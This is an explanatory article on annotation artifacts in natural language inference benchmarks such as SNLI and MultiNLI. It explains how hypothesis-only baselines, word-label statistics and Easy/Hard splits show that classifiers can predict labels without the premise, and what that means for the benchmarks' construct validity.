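# Annotation artifacts and whether language-inference benchmarks measured inference

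## How inference benchmarks were built and what their scores were taken to show

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A system answers with one of three labels: *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* if neither holds. Older work calls the task recognizing textual entailment. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) notes that many authors use the two names interchangeably.

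For several years NLI was a standard way to test whether a computer system understood language. The two best-known benchmarks, or fixed sets of questions with known answers, are the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI, 2015) and the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MultiNLI or MNLI, 2018). Scores on both rose quickly, and researchers tended to interpret the rise as progress in understanding. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) cast doubt on that interpretation by showing that a simple text classifier could label about two thirds of SNLI correctly without access to the premises.

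The instructions for SNLI's writers contain a compact example of the task. The premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", and there is one hypothesis for each label:

- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors, so the entailed sentence has to be true. The neutral sentence could be true or false, because the premise doesn't say whether the dogs are puppies or mention a stick. The last sentence is a contradiction because the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once. Each label depends on the premise as well as the hypothesis. If the premise described two dogs sitting on a sofa, for example, the sentence about the couch would no longer be a contradiction. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky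 and colleagues (2018) set a minimum requirement that interesting inference should depend on both sentences.

"Follows from" has a looser sense in NLI than in logic, where a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true in every situation where the premise is true. Poliak quotes the guidelines of an early entailment dataset, which also allow inferences that are "very probable (but not completely certain)". The right answer is therefore what careful readers with some knowledge of the world would conclude, and such readers sometimes disagree.

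### Writing SNLI and MultiNLI

Early NLI datasets were small. FraCaS, a test suite that linguists wrote by hand in the 1990s, has about 350 examples, too few to train a neural network. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues paid about 2,500 members of the public to write examples through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 caption pairs, roughly a hundred times as many as any earlier dataset of the kind.

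The captions tied both sentences in a pair to one scene, which settled most doubts about whether they described the same event. For example, a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both describe the same sinking; otherwise the pair is neutral. To check the labels, Bowman and colleagues sent about a tenth of the pairs to four more workers, who each chose a label. At least three of the five people, counting the pair's original writer, agreed on 98 percent of these pairs, and all five agreed on 58 percent. The majority choice became the "gold" label.

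Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, kept this procedure for MultiNLI but changed the texts. They argued that photo captions are too short and concrete to test much of the language. Words about time, belief or obligation hardly matter in captions, and the best systems were already within a few points of human accuracy on SNLI. Their premises came from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and fiction. For each premise, one of 387 workers again wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The corpus has about 433,000 pairs. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so the test examples are divided into a *matched* set from those five genres and a *mismatched* set from the other five.

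The writing procedure pairs every premise with all three labels, so the premise alone carries almost no information about which label is right. If a single sentence reveals the label, it will be the hypothesis, which a worker wrote with a label already in mind.

### Elicited, judged and recast data

Asking people to write hypotheses is only one way to make NLI data. Poliak and colleagues sort ten datasets by how their makers obtained the hypotheses and labels.

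| Method | Source of the hypothesis | Source of the label | Examples, with approximate number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited | A person writes it to fit a requested label | The request itself, sometimes checked by others | SNLI (570,000), MultiNLI (433,000) |
| Judged | A program or an existing text | A person who reads the finished pair | SICK (10,000), SciTail (25,000) |
| Recast | A program converts data from another task | The annotations of that other task | DPR (3,400), FN+ (150,000) |

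To build SICK, researchers used rules to make new sentences from existing ones, and workers then labelled the pairs. SciTail's developers turned school science questions and their answers into statements, automatically paired these with sentences from science texts, and had workers judge each pair. DPR began as a test of whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to, and was converted to inference pairs by replacing the pronoun with each possible referent. Given "People raise dogs because they are obedient", replacing "they" with "dogs" produces a hypothesis that follows from the sentence, while replacing it with "people" produces one that does not.

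Elicitation is attractive because each prompt yields three labelled pairs, with the labels evenly balanced. It is also the only one of these methods in which a person writes a sentence to fit a particular label. The other methods have weaknesses too. Bowman and colleagues mention that SICK's partly automatic construction introduced spurious patterns. In FN+, a program made the non-entailed hypotheses by swapping in a word that annotators had rejected as a paraphrase. The results were sometimes ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations", and a reader could guess the label of that sentence without seeing any premise.

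### Why a pattern in the training data is also in the test data

Developers train a system on a set of labelled pairs, called the training set, then run it on a test set of pairs that were not in the training set. Accuracy is the fraction of test pairs that the system labels correctly. When the three labels are balanced, a system that always gives the same label has an accuracy of about one third. On SNLI, the figure is 34.3 percent.

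SNLI and MultiNLI both keep test premises out of the training data to help detect memorization. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 test pairs and 10,000 pairs for tuning systems, and no premise caption appears in more than one set. For MultiNLI, Williams and colleagues picked 2,000 test pairs at random from each genre and also kept each premise to one set. But neither team separated the writers, so the same people wrote sentences for both the training and test sets, following the same instructions.

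In this literature, a cue is a surface feature of an example that predicts its label in a given dataset. Negation is one such cue. Williams and colleagues found that 48 percent of the examples containing a negation in MultiNLI's development data were contradictions, compared with about a third of all examples. If the same process generated the training and test pairs, this proportion is the same in both, apart from sampling error. A system that learns the association in training will therefore score higher on the test, and more training data will only make its estimate of the proportion more exact.

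An annotation artifact is a cue that got into the dataset through the way people wrote or labelled the examples. Gururangan and colleagues, who introduced the term, give the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". A worker asked to contradict it wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Denying something in the premise is a quick way to contradict it, and when many workers do this, "not" becomes a sign of contradiction. The label on this pair is correct, and Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts skew the sample as a whole without making any single example wrong. Having further annotators check the labels, as happened for both corpora, therefore cannot remove them.

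A system that relies on such cues has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that works only while the cues predict the right answers. A crude example is "answer contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains *not*". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned position rather than shape. Accuracy on test pictures that share the training layout cannot show which of the two a network has learned.

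Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, recommend having different people write the training and test sets. They found that 380 annotators wrote about 402,500 MultiNLI examples, and that the most productive one wrote almost a tenth of them. When they held out groups of five annotators from training, the change in accuracy on those annotators' MultiNLI examples ranged from a 4.6-point drop to a 2.5-point gain. On a science question-answering dataset with far fewer writers, the same procedure lowered accuracy by up to 23 points. Personal habits thus seem to explain little of the score on MultiNLI. Using different writers for the test set would not remove habits that most writers share when they follow the same instructions, since the new writers would have them too.

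### From accuracy to understanding

The argument that NLI tests understanding predates both corpora, and Poliak and colleagues collect several versions of it. Condoravdi and colleagues argued in 2003 that NLI is a necessary measure for any language-understanding system because it requires many distinct types of reasoning. Goldberg wrote in 2017 that "solving [NLI] perfectly entails human level understanding of language". Nangia, Williams and colleagues said in *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* that a system must handle "nearly the full complexity of natural language understanding" to do well at NLI.

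These claims differ in strength. If inference is necessary for understanding, a system that fails at it does not understand language, but one that succeeds might not either. Goldberg's claim is that success does imply understanding, but only if the solution is perfect. All of these claims are about the task in general. Concluding from a high score that a system understands language also requires assuming that high accuracy on a particular set of pairs amounts to being good at the task, and the arguments for NLI do not support that assumption.

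The best SNLI result that Bowman and colleagues reported in 2015 was 78.2 percent. A year later, *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016) reported 88.0 percent, close to the 89.0 percent rate at which an individual worker's label matched the gold label. But there were early signs of trouble. The 78.2 percent came from a simple classifier whose features were mostly words and word pairs, and without those features its accuracy fell to 50.4 percent. Bowman and colleagues called its success surprising and noted that their models sometimes used lexical cues to "shortcut" inference. For example, all of the models judged that "A girl can't stand the ocean" follows from "A young girl throws sand toward the ocean".

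MultiNLI's mismatched test set, which uses genres absent from the training data, seemed to guard against systems that had learned only the patterns of their training genres. In the 2017 competition that Nangia and colleagues ran, the best single system scored 74.5 percent on the matched set and 73.5 percent on the mismatched one. The organizers took such small gaps to suggest that the systems had learned representations of sentence meaning that were reasonably independent of the type of text. But cues in the hypotheses could also explain the small gap. A change of genre changes the premises but leaves the task of writing hypotheses almost the same, so the cues could carry over from one genre to the next.

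MultiNLI became more influential as part of GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a suite of nine English tasks introduced in *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). Four of the nine are inference tasks, two of them recast from other data, and MultiNLI is by far the largest of the four. A public leaderboard ranked systems by their average score over all nine. Wang and colleagues already knew of the work on artifacts and checked a small diagnostic set they had built for them, with reassuring results, but the average used MultiNLI's standard test set. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the average rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019, compared with 87.1 for people with brief training. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a harder successor, soon reported that systems had passed non-expert humans on GLUE.

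Developers of large language models now rarely report scores on natural language inference (NLI) benchmarks. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that, among the major releases, only the GPT-3 paper had reported an NLI score. Researchers who work on inference still use the old benchmarks. For example, *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) evaluates its systems on SNLI, MultiNLI and SICK.

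In all these cases, accuracy is a measurable proxy for the ability to infer. Labeling MultiNLI pairs has little use in itself, and accuracy is of interest because it is supposed to track that ability. Researchers outside NLI also treat the two as the same. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself.

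Whether a benchmark can be trusted as a proxy for an ability depends on its construct validity, a term from psychological testing for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task that stands for it and a metric that scores the task. For MultiNLI these would be inference, the labelling of sentence pairs, and accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote in which the link between phenomenon and task was weak. Rats in a maze seemed able to distinguish subtle differences of colour, but the ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint on the walls. The rats' scores had been real, but the test had very low construct validity as a measure of colour vision.

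Did scores on SNLI and MultiNLI ever depend on inference, and if they failed to, when did the failure begin? The cues may have been enough to undermine the test from release, in which case the modest scores of 2015 were as doubtful as the near-human scores that followed. Or accuracy may at first have tracked the ability to infer, then stopped tracking it as researchers optimized their models for the score, which is known as a Goodhart effect. It may also have taken both the cues and the optimization to make the scores unreliable.

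## Classifiers that never see the premise

The most direct way to check whether a dataset's labels depend on the premise is to take the premise away. A classifier that reads only the hypothesis cannot compare two sentences, so whatever it achieves beyond guessing has to come from the hypotheses alone. Researchers call a classifier that works from part of each example a partial-input baseline, and the usual version for NLI is the hypothesis-only baseline. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the general procedure in four steps. For NLI they are:

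1. Choose the part of each example to keep, here the hypothesis.
2. Delete the premise from every training pair and every test pair, leaving the labels as they are.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the hypotheses and their labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test hypotheses.

The classifier has to beat the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. If the hypotheses carried no information about the labels, no classifier could reliably do better than that. The retraining in step 3 matters because a model trained on full pairs would have had no examples without a premise in its training data, and might score low for that reason alone.

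Earlier work had hinted at the problem. Poliak and colleagues cite several researchers who did well with simple features on data from the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a series of competitions that began in the mid-2000s. Vanderwende and Dolan (2006) and Blake (2007) showed how much sentence structure alone could contribute. In 2009 MacCartney used a model that ignores word order to compare the first three RTE test sets, and found the second about 4 percent easier than the first and the third about 9 percent easier. Gururangan and colleagues cite a similar finding by Lai and Hockenmaier, who showed in 2014 that negation, shared words and pairs such as "dog" and "animal" strongly predicted the labels in SICK.

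Finding shared words or related word pairs requires comparing two sentences, which is part of the task. A classifier without the premise has nothing to compare the hypothesis with. Three groups independently published results from such classifiers in 2018.

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies a text by its words and pairs of adjacent words. On SNLI it scored 67.0 percent, against 34.3 percent for the majority class. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9 percent on the matched test set and 52.3 percent on the mismatched one, against about 35 percent for the majority class. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results. FastText scored only 1.6 points lower on the mismatched set, which contains genres not seen in training, so the cues carry over across genres.

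Some of the classifier's correct answers on SNLI are lucky guesses, so its 67 percent accuracy overstates the share of pairs whose labels are determined by cues. Suppose, as a simplification, that cues determine the labels of a fraction *k* of the test pairs and that the classifier guesses the rest with the majority class's accuracy. For SNLI, *k* + 0.343(1 − *k*) = 0.67, so *k* is about one half. The same calculation gives a little under 30 percent for MultiNLI's matched set. In practice, most cues only make a label more likely, but the calculation gives a better idea of the scale of the problem than the raw accuracy does.

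Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, used an even simpler method, naive Bayes. For each label, the classifier multiplies the label's overall frequency by the probability of each word of the hypothesis given that label:

P(label) × P(word 1 | label) × P(word 2 | label) × …

The classifier then picks the label with the largest product. It scored 63.3 percent on SNLI, and a significance test found a probability of less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰ that such a lead over the majority-class baseline would arise by chance. On SICK, it scored 56.7 percent, exactly the same as always guessing the majority class.

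All of these scores are lower bounds on how well labels can be predicted from the hypotheses alone, because a better classifier may score higher. Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network that reached 69.0 percent on SNLI. A year later, Feng and colleagues reached 70.1 percent with BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text.

### Ten datasets compared

Poliak and colleagues ran the experiment on ten datasets. They started from InferSent, a competitive NLI network that encodes each sentence separately before classifying the pair, and kept only the half that reads the hypothesis. Four of their datasets need a word of explanation:

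- SPR's hypotheses attribute a property to a participant in an event, as in "The judge was aware of the dismissing".
- For JOCI, programs generated the hypotheses and people rated how likely each one was.
- In ADD-1, the hypothesis is the premise with one adjective added or removed.
- In MPE, the premise consists of four captions of the same photograph.

The table shows test-set accuracy, except for MultiNLI, where Poliak and colleagues used the matched development data because the test labels were not public.

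| Method | Dataset | Approximate number of pairs | Majority class (%) | Hypothesis only (%) | Gain in points, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited | SNLI | 570,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 | 35 |
| Elicited | MultiNLI | 433,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 | 20 |
| Judged | SciTail | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 | 7 |
| Judged | JOCI | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 | 5 |
| Judged | SICK | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0 |
| Judged | MPE | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0 |
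| Judged | ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0 |
| Recast | SPR | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 | 21 |
| Recast | FN+ | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 4 |
| Recast | DPR | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

The classifier beat the majority-class baseline on six of the ten datasets. Its gain in percentage points was by far the largest on SNLI, and its gains relative to the baseline were largest on the two elicited datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. This is what one would expect if writing a sentence to fit a label leaves traces of the label in the sentence. However, Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by method of construction. For instance, the classifier gained as many points on SPR as on MultiNLI, although nobody wrote SPR's hypotheses to fit a label.

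Dataset size also complicates the comparison. The four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest, and on each the classifier gave the most common label every time. A neural network may need more than a few thousand examples to pick up weak cues. Since both elicited datasets are very large, the table cannot fully separate the effect of elicitation from that of size. Tsuchiya's comparison of SNLI and SICK has the same weakness, because SNLI has about 120 times as many training pairs. Tsuchiya suspected that the difference came from how people had written SNLI's hypotheses, since both datasets draw on captions from the same photo collection and have similar vocabularies.

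The gains do not all have the same cause. In FN+, the classifier seems to have used bad grammar as a clue. Poliak and colleagues read samples of its output and found that 88 percent of the hypotheses it had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20 percent of those correctly labelled as not entailed. This is a flaw in the data, since grammar has nothing to do with whether one sentence follows from another.

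SPR is a less clear case. The classifier correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", which requires only knowing that experts are people and campaigns are not. Without premises, it scored 86.6 percent, above the best published result for systems given both sentences (80.6 percent). Poliak and colleagues regard this kind of knowledge as a legitimate part of understanding language, but not as the interesting part of inference. They cite a definition by Glickman and colleagues on which a premise entails a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis more probable. A premise can do little to make "Experts were sentient" more probable, because we already know that experts are sentient. A high hypothesis-only score therefore always means that the premise is partly redundant, but not necessarily because of an annotation artifact.

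### The Easy and Hard subsets

A hypothesis-only classifier can also sort the test examples. Gururangan and colleagues called the pairs that fastText labelled correctly *Easy* and the rest *Hard*. They then retrained three strong full-input models on the original training data and tested them on each subset. The models were the Decomposable Attention Model (DAM), the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN). The table gives their accuracy in percent.

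| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, Easy | MultiNLI matched, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Every model scored 20 to 30 points lower on the Hard pairs than on the Easy ones. The overall score is the average of the two subsets, weighted by size. About 67 percent of SNLI's test pairs are Easy, so DIIN's weighted average is 0.67 × 93.4 + 0.33 × 72.7, or about 86.6, which matches the reported 86.5 up to rounding.

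Gururangan and colleagues concluded, correctly, that most of the models' success comes from Easy examples, but most of the test set is also Easy. A model that was equally accurate on both subsets would get 67 percent of its correct answers from Easy examples. DIIN got 72 percent of its correct answers from them, only five percentage points more.

Accuracy on the Hard pairs is more informative. A model that followed only fastText's cues would score 0 percent on them, because the Hard subset contains only pairs that fastText got wrong. DIIN scored 72.7 percent, so it must have used something else. It may have compared the two sentences, as the task requires. It may have learned cues in the hypotheses that fastText missed, but this probably explains little, since stronger hypothesis-only classifiers improve on fastText by only a few points. It may also have used cues that are visible only with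 both sentences, such as how many words they share. The split cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but it does show that the best models of 2018 did more than reproduce fastText's answers.

The drop from Easy to Hard may also have more than one cause. In Hard pairs, the usual cues point to the wrong label, so a model that gives those cues any weight will do worse. Gururangan and colleagues make the related point that removing every contradiction that contains "no" from a dataset would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it would become a cue for those labels instead.

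Disputed labels may also account for some of the drop. When a writer intends one label and the other annotators choose another, the wording still reflects the writer's intention, so the pair is likely to fall in the Hard subset. Even careful readers would disagree about some of these pairs. Gururangan and colleagues did not report human accuracy on the Hard examples, which would have shown how much of the drop to expect from a reader who uses no cues.

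Tsuchiya independently divided SNLI in the same way, using naive Bayes, and tested two neural networks based on the LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word. One scored 87.8 percent on the easy part and 57.8 percent on the hard part, and the other scored 90.1 and 65.6 percent. When Tsuchiya replaced every word of the premises with a placeholder, the trained networks still scored 66.0 and 56.7 percent on the easy part, but only about a third on the hard part. The networks had therefore learned cues in the hypotheses during ordinary training, although this does not establish how much they rely on those cues when a premise is available.

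### Why a score at chance does not rule out cues

A high hypothesis-only score shows that the hypotheses carry information about the labels. A low score does not rule out artifacts, since it shows only that one classifier could not predict the labels from one part of the input.

A hypothesis-only classifier may also score at chance because it is too weak. In DPR, for example, each hypothesis contains the whole premise with the pronoun filled in. In one that involves dogs and people, anyone who knows a little about dogs can tell that the dogs are the obedient ones. Poliak and colleagues remark that this format should suit a hypothesis-only approach especially well, yet their classifier did no better than chance. The hypotheses contained the necessary information, but a 2018 network trained on a few thousand examples could not extract it.

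A cue may also be invisible in either sentence alone. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by planting artificial cues in SNLI. In their simplest version, they made three copies of each example, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. The three copies have the same hypothesis and different labels, so a hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance, while a full-input model can read the answer off the premise. A premise-only baseline would catch this trick, so they devised another that it would miss. They added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and one to the hypothesis (B, D or F), and let the combination determine the label:

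| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so neither the A in the premise nor the B in the hypothesis gives any information about the label on its own, but together they determine it. If the data consisted only of these code words, both partial-input baselines would score at chance, and a full-input model could score 100 percent without any inference.

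Feng and colleagues then looked for natural cues of this sort in SNLI. Their BERT classifier was 88.3 percent accurate on full pairs and 70.1 percent accurate on hypotheses alone. When they also gave the hypothesis-only version the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose to 74.6 percent. The 29.9 percent of pairs that the hypothesis-only version got wrong had counted as hard (they made the split with their own classifier, not fastText), so the gain of 4.5 points amounts to 15 percent of the hard pairs.

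In one of these examples, the premise describes a boy smiling at a camera, and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". Given only the hypothesis, the classifier predicted entailment. Given the word "camera" from the premise as well, it correctly predicted contradiction. Feng and colleagues searched for the training examples that the classifier represented most similarly, and found several in which a child in the premise smiles at a camera and a child in the hypothesis cries. People in SNLI's photographs tend to smile at cameras, so "camera" suggests a smile even though the classifier's input doesn't mention one.

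Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a human reader. That seems right for "camera", but less so for their example where the last noun is "train" (from "toy train") and the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys". Even one noun is part of the premise, so some of the 4.5 points may come from ordinary but incomplete evidence about the scene. The figure is best taken as a rough upper estimate of what this one cue contributes, and there may be many other cues that nobody has looked for.

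SICK shows that a real dataset can pass the hypothesis-only test and still contain strong cues. Poliak and colleagues and Tsuchiya both found that a hypothesis-only classifier did no better on it than the majority class, but Lai and Hockenmaier had already reported that simple lexical features predict its labels. Two of those features, shared words and related word pairs, can't be computed without the premise. The third, negation, can appear in the hypothesis, but accuracy can fail to reveal its effect because SICK's labels are unbalanced. About 57 percent of its test pairs are neutral and 15 percent are contradictions. If a word doubled the chance of contradiction to about 30 percent, "neutral" could still be the best guess, and the classifier's accuracy would not change. Tsuchiya's naive Bayes classifier predicted "neutral" for all but eight of SICK's 4,927 test pairs.

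### Hypothesis-only checks in recent datasets

The baseline is easy to run, and researchers gradually began to report it for new datasets. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, surveyed inference and reading comprehension datasets and counted three dataset papers with checks of this kind in 2018 and seven in 2019. They found no information about spurious cues for 36 of the 75 datasets they examined.

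Researchers still report the hypothesis-only baseline for SNLI. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports 61.6 percent for ELECTRA-small, a compact pretrained language model, and argues, as Poliak and colleagues had, that the hypothesis-only score should replace the majority class as the figure to beat. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports 57.7 percent. Both figures are well below the 67.0 percent that fastText reached on the same dataset in 2018. The score depends on how well the baseline works, and a weak baseline makes a dataset appear to have fewer artifacts than it does.

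Language models now write many datasets, which raises the question of whether the cues in SNLI came from human habits or from the instructions given to its workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the same instructions and had each model write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. BERT classifiers trained on these hypotheses alone scored between 86 and 96 percent, compared with 72 percent on SNLI. A naive Bayes classifier using only ten words scored above 60 percent on each machine-written dataset.

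Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of GPT-4's pairs by hand and agreed with 94 percent of the labels, slightly more than for SNLI. But a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 88 percent on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72 percent on SNLI's. GPT-4 apparently used many of the same patterns as the human writers, and used them more consistently. This suggests that the task itself produces some of the cues, although GPT-4 may also have learned the patterns from human text.

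Some papers draw the wrong conclusion from their own baseline. In *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference*, Shaik, Sadat and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of sentences from research articles and sorted them into four equally common classes. Models that saw both sentences had a macro F1 (the average over classes of a score that combines precision and recall) of about 78, and models trained and tested on the second sentence alone scored 54.6 and 56.5. Shaik and colleagues inferred from the drop that their data has no hypothesis-only artifacts, but random guessing would score only about 25.

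The drop shows only that the first sentence helps. The second sentence alone still reveals a good deal about the label, since 55 is well above the 25 or so expected from random guessing. Annotation is probably not the cause, because scientists wrote these sentences for their own articles. In one "contrasting" pair, the second sentence says that the effectiveness of a method "has not been explored", which suggests a contrast with earlier work regardless of the first sentence.

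*Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, a Hebrew benchmark paper from November 2026, reports hypothesis-only accuracy for each dataset on 708 items with equally common labels, alongside the chance level of 33.3 percent and a margin of error of 3.6 points. Balancing the labels avoids the problem with SICK, where a large majority class could hide a moderate cue.

In other cases, the hypothesis-only test is not really a baseline. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 2,160 items about Southeast Asian cultures. GPT-5.2 wrote the sentences and native speakers checked them. When two chat models from the Gemma family saw only the hypotheses, their F1 scores were 21 to 29, below the 33.3 expected from random guessing. The paper takes these scores as a sign that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts.

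However, they only prompted the Gemma models and did not train them on hypotheses and labels, which leaves out step 3 of the procedure, so the models had no opportunity to learn which words go with which label in the dataset. Without a premise, a chat model might reasonably answer "neutral" nearly every time. Always giving the same answer produces an F1 of about 17 when three labels are equally common, so scores in the twenties are unsurprising and provide almost no evidence about cues.

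As another precaution, Chomphooyod and colleagues discarded or rewrote items that a word-based classifier or an existing NLI model had labelled correctly, so all of SEA-NLI resembles a Hard subset for those two systems. They also tested a rule that uses only hypothesis length, labelling the longest hypotheses as entailments and the shortest as neutral. On the more difficult part of the English data, this rule had an F1 of 54.0, more than twice the score of either prompted model. They attribute this to a surplus of entailments there, an explanation they could have tested by comparing the rule with a majority-class baseline.

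## Word patterns in the data and a theory of how they arise

The accuracy of a hypothesis-only classifier shows how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels, but not which words are responsible. Researchers can find those words by counting, without any model of inference. For each word, they count the training examples that contain it and see how those examples divide among the labels. Poliak and colleagues summarize the result as a conditional probability:

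p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports that "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples in SNLI's training set, so p(contradiction | nobody) is 2,368 / 2,381, or about 0.995. If the word carried no information about the label, this probability would be about one third.

Gururangan and colleagues used a related measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

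PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

PMI is zero when the word and the label are independent, and positive when they occur together more often than independence would predict. Since p(word, label) / p(word) is p(label | word), the formula simplifies to log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]. For example, Proebsting and Poliak counted 1,747 uses of "sleeping" in the hypotheses of a third of SNLI's training data, and 84 percent of them were in contradictions. The PMI of "sleeping" and contradiction is therefore log(0.84 / 0.333), or about 0.92 with natural logarithms. With three equally common labels, the highest possible value is log 3, or about 1.10.

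When the labels are balanced, both measures rank words in the same order, and both overrate rare words. A word that occurs only once has a p(label | word) of 1 for whichever label it has. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count to correct for this. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, then counts as 105 out of 305, or 0.34, which is almost uninformative. "Nobody" counts as 2,468 out of 2,681, which is still 0.92.

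### The cues in SNLI and MultiNLI

The table shows some of the words that Gururangan and colleagues found to have the highest PMI with each label, and the writing strategies that probably produced them.

| Label | SNLI | MultiNLI | Probable strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, outside, animal, instrument, least | some, something, sometimes, various | Replace a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
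| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite | because, popular, many | Add a detail, a cause or a purpose |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat, tv | no, never, nothing | Deny the premise or describe something incompatible with it |

A worker can replace "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument" and be sure the new sentence is still true. For a neutral sentence, the worker can add a motive the caption doesn't mention. "Sleeping" contradicts almost anything a person in a photograph might be doing, and "cat" is probably common in contradictions because so many of the photographs show dogs. Poliak and colleagues noticed that three of their ten most common contradiction words referred to sleep and four more to absence ("Nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty"). They suggested that workers had no incentive to think of less obvious contradictions.

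Most of these words are rare. Even "sleeping", one of the more common ones, appears in only about 3 percent of SNLI's contradictions. Proebsting and Poliak's naive Bayes classifier scored 64 percent with SNLI's full vocabulary, but barely beat the majority-class baseline when restricted to the ten most informative words. The cues are therefore spread over many words, and deleting a few of the worst would not remove the problem.

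The length of a hypothesis is also a cue to its label. Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60 percent of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. Some workers seem to have written entailments just by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8 percent of SNLI's entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the other pairs.

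The patterns are weaker in MultiNLI than in SNLI, which is consistent with MultiNLI's lower hypothesis-only scores. Serrano and colleagues measured how far the label proportions of each word occurring at least 100 times were from one third. The average gap was 0.057 in SNLI and 0.022 in MultiNLI. These figures understate the skew in the hypotheses because they also include words from the premises, and each premise appears with all three labels.

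MPE's captions come from the same photo collection as SNLI's, but nobody wrote MPE's hypotheses to fit a label. Among the words Poliak and colleagues list as most closely tied to each label, p(label | word) is above 0.8 for every word in SNLI but mostly between 0.5 and 0.7 in MPE. The photographs' subject matter alone therefore cannot explain SNLI's cues.

### The example in the instructions

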